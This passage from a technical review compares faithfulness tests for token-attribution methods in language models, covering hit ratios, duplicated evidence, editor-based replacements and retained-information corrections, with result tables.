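| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TDD | 15.6% | 3.4% | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
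| AT2 | 21.2% | 6.6% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

Hit ratios fall steeply as prompts get longer, but much of the fall comes from the growing number of irrelevant tokens. A prompt of 10,000 tokens has about ten times as many of these as one of 1,000, so even a tiny score for each adds up to a large total. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods collapse in long prompts, but a fairer comparison divides the average score of a relevant token by that of an irrelevant one. For AT2 on Mistral, this ratio rises from 3.3 at 1,000 tokens to 8.2 at 10,000. For the gradient norm, it stays near 1.5, so the gradient hardly distinguishes the two groups at either length.

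The hit ratio also assumes that the irrelevant text has no effect on the answer. This is reasonable for the text's content, but the model may still respond to its punctuation or length, and a faithful method would then give it some score. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this by replacing parts of the text and measuring the change in the password's probability. The hit ratio also favors ABO, because ABO's penalty discourages small scores on many tokens, and such scores lower the hit ratio.

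Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues used only the ranking of the tokens. They removed the lowest-scored tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured accuracy. With half the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 79.6% with gradient-norm rankings and 81.2% with AT2 rankings. With 95% removed, accuracy was 10.1% with the gradient norm, 36.2% with AT2 and 51.2% with ABO. The gradient norm was therefore good enough to identify text the model did not need, but not to find the few tokens it needed most.

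### Do any tests contain duplicate evidence?

Almost none of the tests so far plants the same evidence twice. Bastings and colleagues use pairs of tokens as shortcuts, but the model needs both tokens, so neither is redundant. Zhang and colleagues put three passwords into one prompt, but the passwords contradict one another, and the model tends to choose the first. Sengupta and colleagues do duplicate instructions to test RISE, but on a very small scale. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varies how often documents repeat a fact and finds that repetition consistently makes attribution worse, but its benchmark traces answers to training documents, not to parts of a prompt.

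Duplicates also occur naturally in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions from two benchmarks of long documents with charts and tables. Both benchmarks mark where the evidence for each answer is. In the main sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had an exact copy of a required fact elsewhere in the document, typically a sentence that repeats a value from a chart. For financial reports, the share was 54%. A language model labelled the copies, and two people checked a sample of its labels. They found a few copies it had missed, so the true shares are probably higher.

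Yuan and colleagues then masked the evidence in questions that a model had answered correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 30 of 32 correctly when they masked only the marked location, but 17 when they masked every known copy. The much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 25 and 9 of 29. For facts without a copy, masking the marked location left the two models with 33% and 16% of their correct answers, respectively. A test that masks one location would therefore wrongly suggest that many answers didn't depend on the fact. The correct answers that remained after masking every known copy may come from training knowledge, guesses or copies that nobody had found.

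The samples are small, but the effect is large in all four models tested. It also affects comprehensiveness. If either the job field or the note is enough on its own to cause a refusal, removing only the top-scored passage leaves the output unchanged, even if the ranking is perfect. Removing the top two reveals the dependence only if the method ranks both copies above everything else. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would rank them that way, but leave-one-out deletion might not, because it gives both copies a score of zero.

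Masking every copy of a fact shows that the answer depends on the fact, but Yuan and colleagues emphasise that it can't show which copy the model read. A tester who planted the password twice would have the same difficulty, because there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the copies. The hit ratio would count any division as correct. A better check would be whether the method's scores correctly predict what happens when the tester removes one copy and when they remove both.

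### Writing natural replacements

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh try to repair the deletion test by replacing important words with fluent text. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill in masked words so that a sentence fits a given label. The test then works as follows:

1. Mask the 10% of tokens that the attribution method scores highest.
2. Ask the editor to fill the gaps in a way that suits the model's second-choice label.
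3. Run the original model on the result. If its prediction has not changed, mask another 10% and repeat, up to 50%.

A more faithful method should need fewer changes, because it directs the editor to the words that matter.

To check that the new text was natural, they measured its probability under the tested model. They called a text unfamiliar if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. The table shows the share of unfamiliar texts for each method of choosing which words to replace, using short film reviews and a general instruction-following version of Gemma-2B.

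| Replacement | Gradient norm | Erasing one token at a time | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors (range of three) | 1–8% | 1–11% | 2–6% |
| Deletion | 20% | 33% | 81% |
| "Unknown word" token | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Mask token | 95% | 93% | 99% |

Deletion produced far more unfamiliar text for KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted surrogate, than for the gradient norm, so a deletion test of these two methods would partly compare how badly each method's deletions damage the sentence. The rankings of the attribution methods were also much more consistent across replacement models with the editors.

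Almost no text appeared to be unfamiliar to a version of Gemma that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned for the task, whatever the replacement. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning makes a model more resistant to damaged text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect such text, so the low figures may instead mean that the detector stopped working.

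One problem with the editor is that it is given the label it should produce, so it writes evidence for another answer instead of neutral text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that it might also exploit quirks of the tested model. But the test handles duplicates sensibly. If "still at school" remains in the note, changing "student" in the job field may not be enough to change the decision, so a method that gives both passages high scores will need fewer changes overall.

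### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests treat each attribution score as the probability of keeping that token in the prompt. A token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, and otherwise its embedding is set to zero. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that these tests favor methods with high average scores, because those methods keep more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089 (higher is better).

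Their correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of tokens. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 keep half the tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.04, which keep 34%. The test repeats this for shares from 5% to 95% and combines the results into one overall score.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but a zero embedding is still an unfamiliar input, as Huang and Chan acknowledge. They also describe a variant that keeps the model's attention as it was for the original prompt, which could help when a prompt states the same fact twice. Normally, a model that loses one copy can shift its attention to the other, which hides its use of the first. Fixing the attention prevents this, so the output should fall more if the model had been using the missing copy.

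### Gradients against perturbations

The repaired tests don't agree on whether gradients or perturbations are more faithful. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh report the average share of tokens that each method had to mask on short film reviews, where lower is better and a failure to change the prediction counts as 50%. These figures are for one of the three editors:

| Method | Fine-tuned Gemma | General Gemma |
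|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 43.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 44.7% |
| Random scores | 44.6% | 44.8% |

The gradient norm and erasure performed about equally well, but their advantage over random scores was much smaller for the general model. On news topics, no method consistently beat random scores for that model. Integrated gradients was at a disadvantage because the test used only five points on the path from a baseline of zeros, far fewer than the method usually needs.

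In ICE's supplementary tests on BERT, the best attribution method depended on the task. On short film reviews, LIME had the best sufficiency score (0.62) and the plain gradient had the worst (0.39). On long film reviews, the plain gradient had the best score (0.52), while LIME scored 0.18. LIME has to estimate many more weights for a long text, which may explain part of the reversal.

Huang and Chan found no clear winner either. They compared the plain gradient with Value Zeroing, which removes the content of one token at a time inside the model. On average over five datasets, the gradient had the higher comprehensiveness score for Llama (0.88 against 0.77), but Value Zeroing had the higher score for Mistral (0.52 against 0.49). The Llama averages depend heavily on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the scores were several times higher than on the other datasets.

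On short reviews, the methods that beat random scores did so mostly when the test kept or removed more than half of the expected text. Someone who wants to highlight five words in a prompt needs a method that beats random scores at much smaller shares. For Mistral on this task, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness of all nine methods, higher than the method Huang and Chan designed. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence for another, and a user should at least check that an attribution beats random scores on their own model and task.
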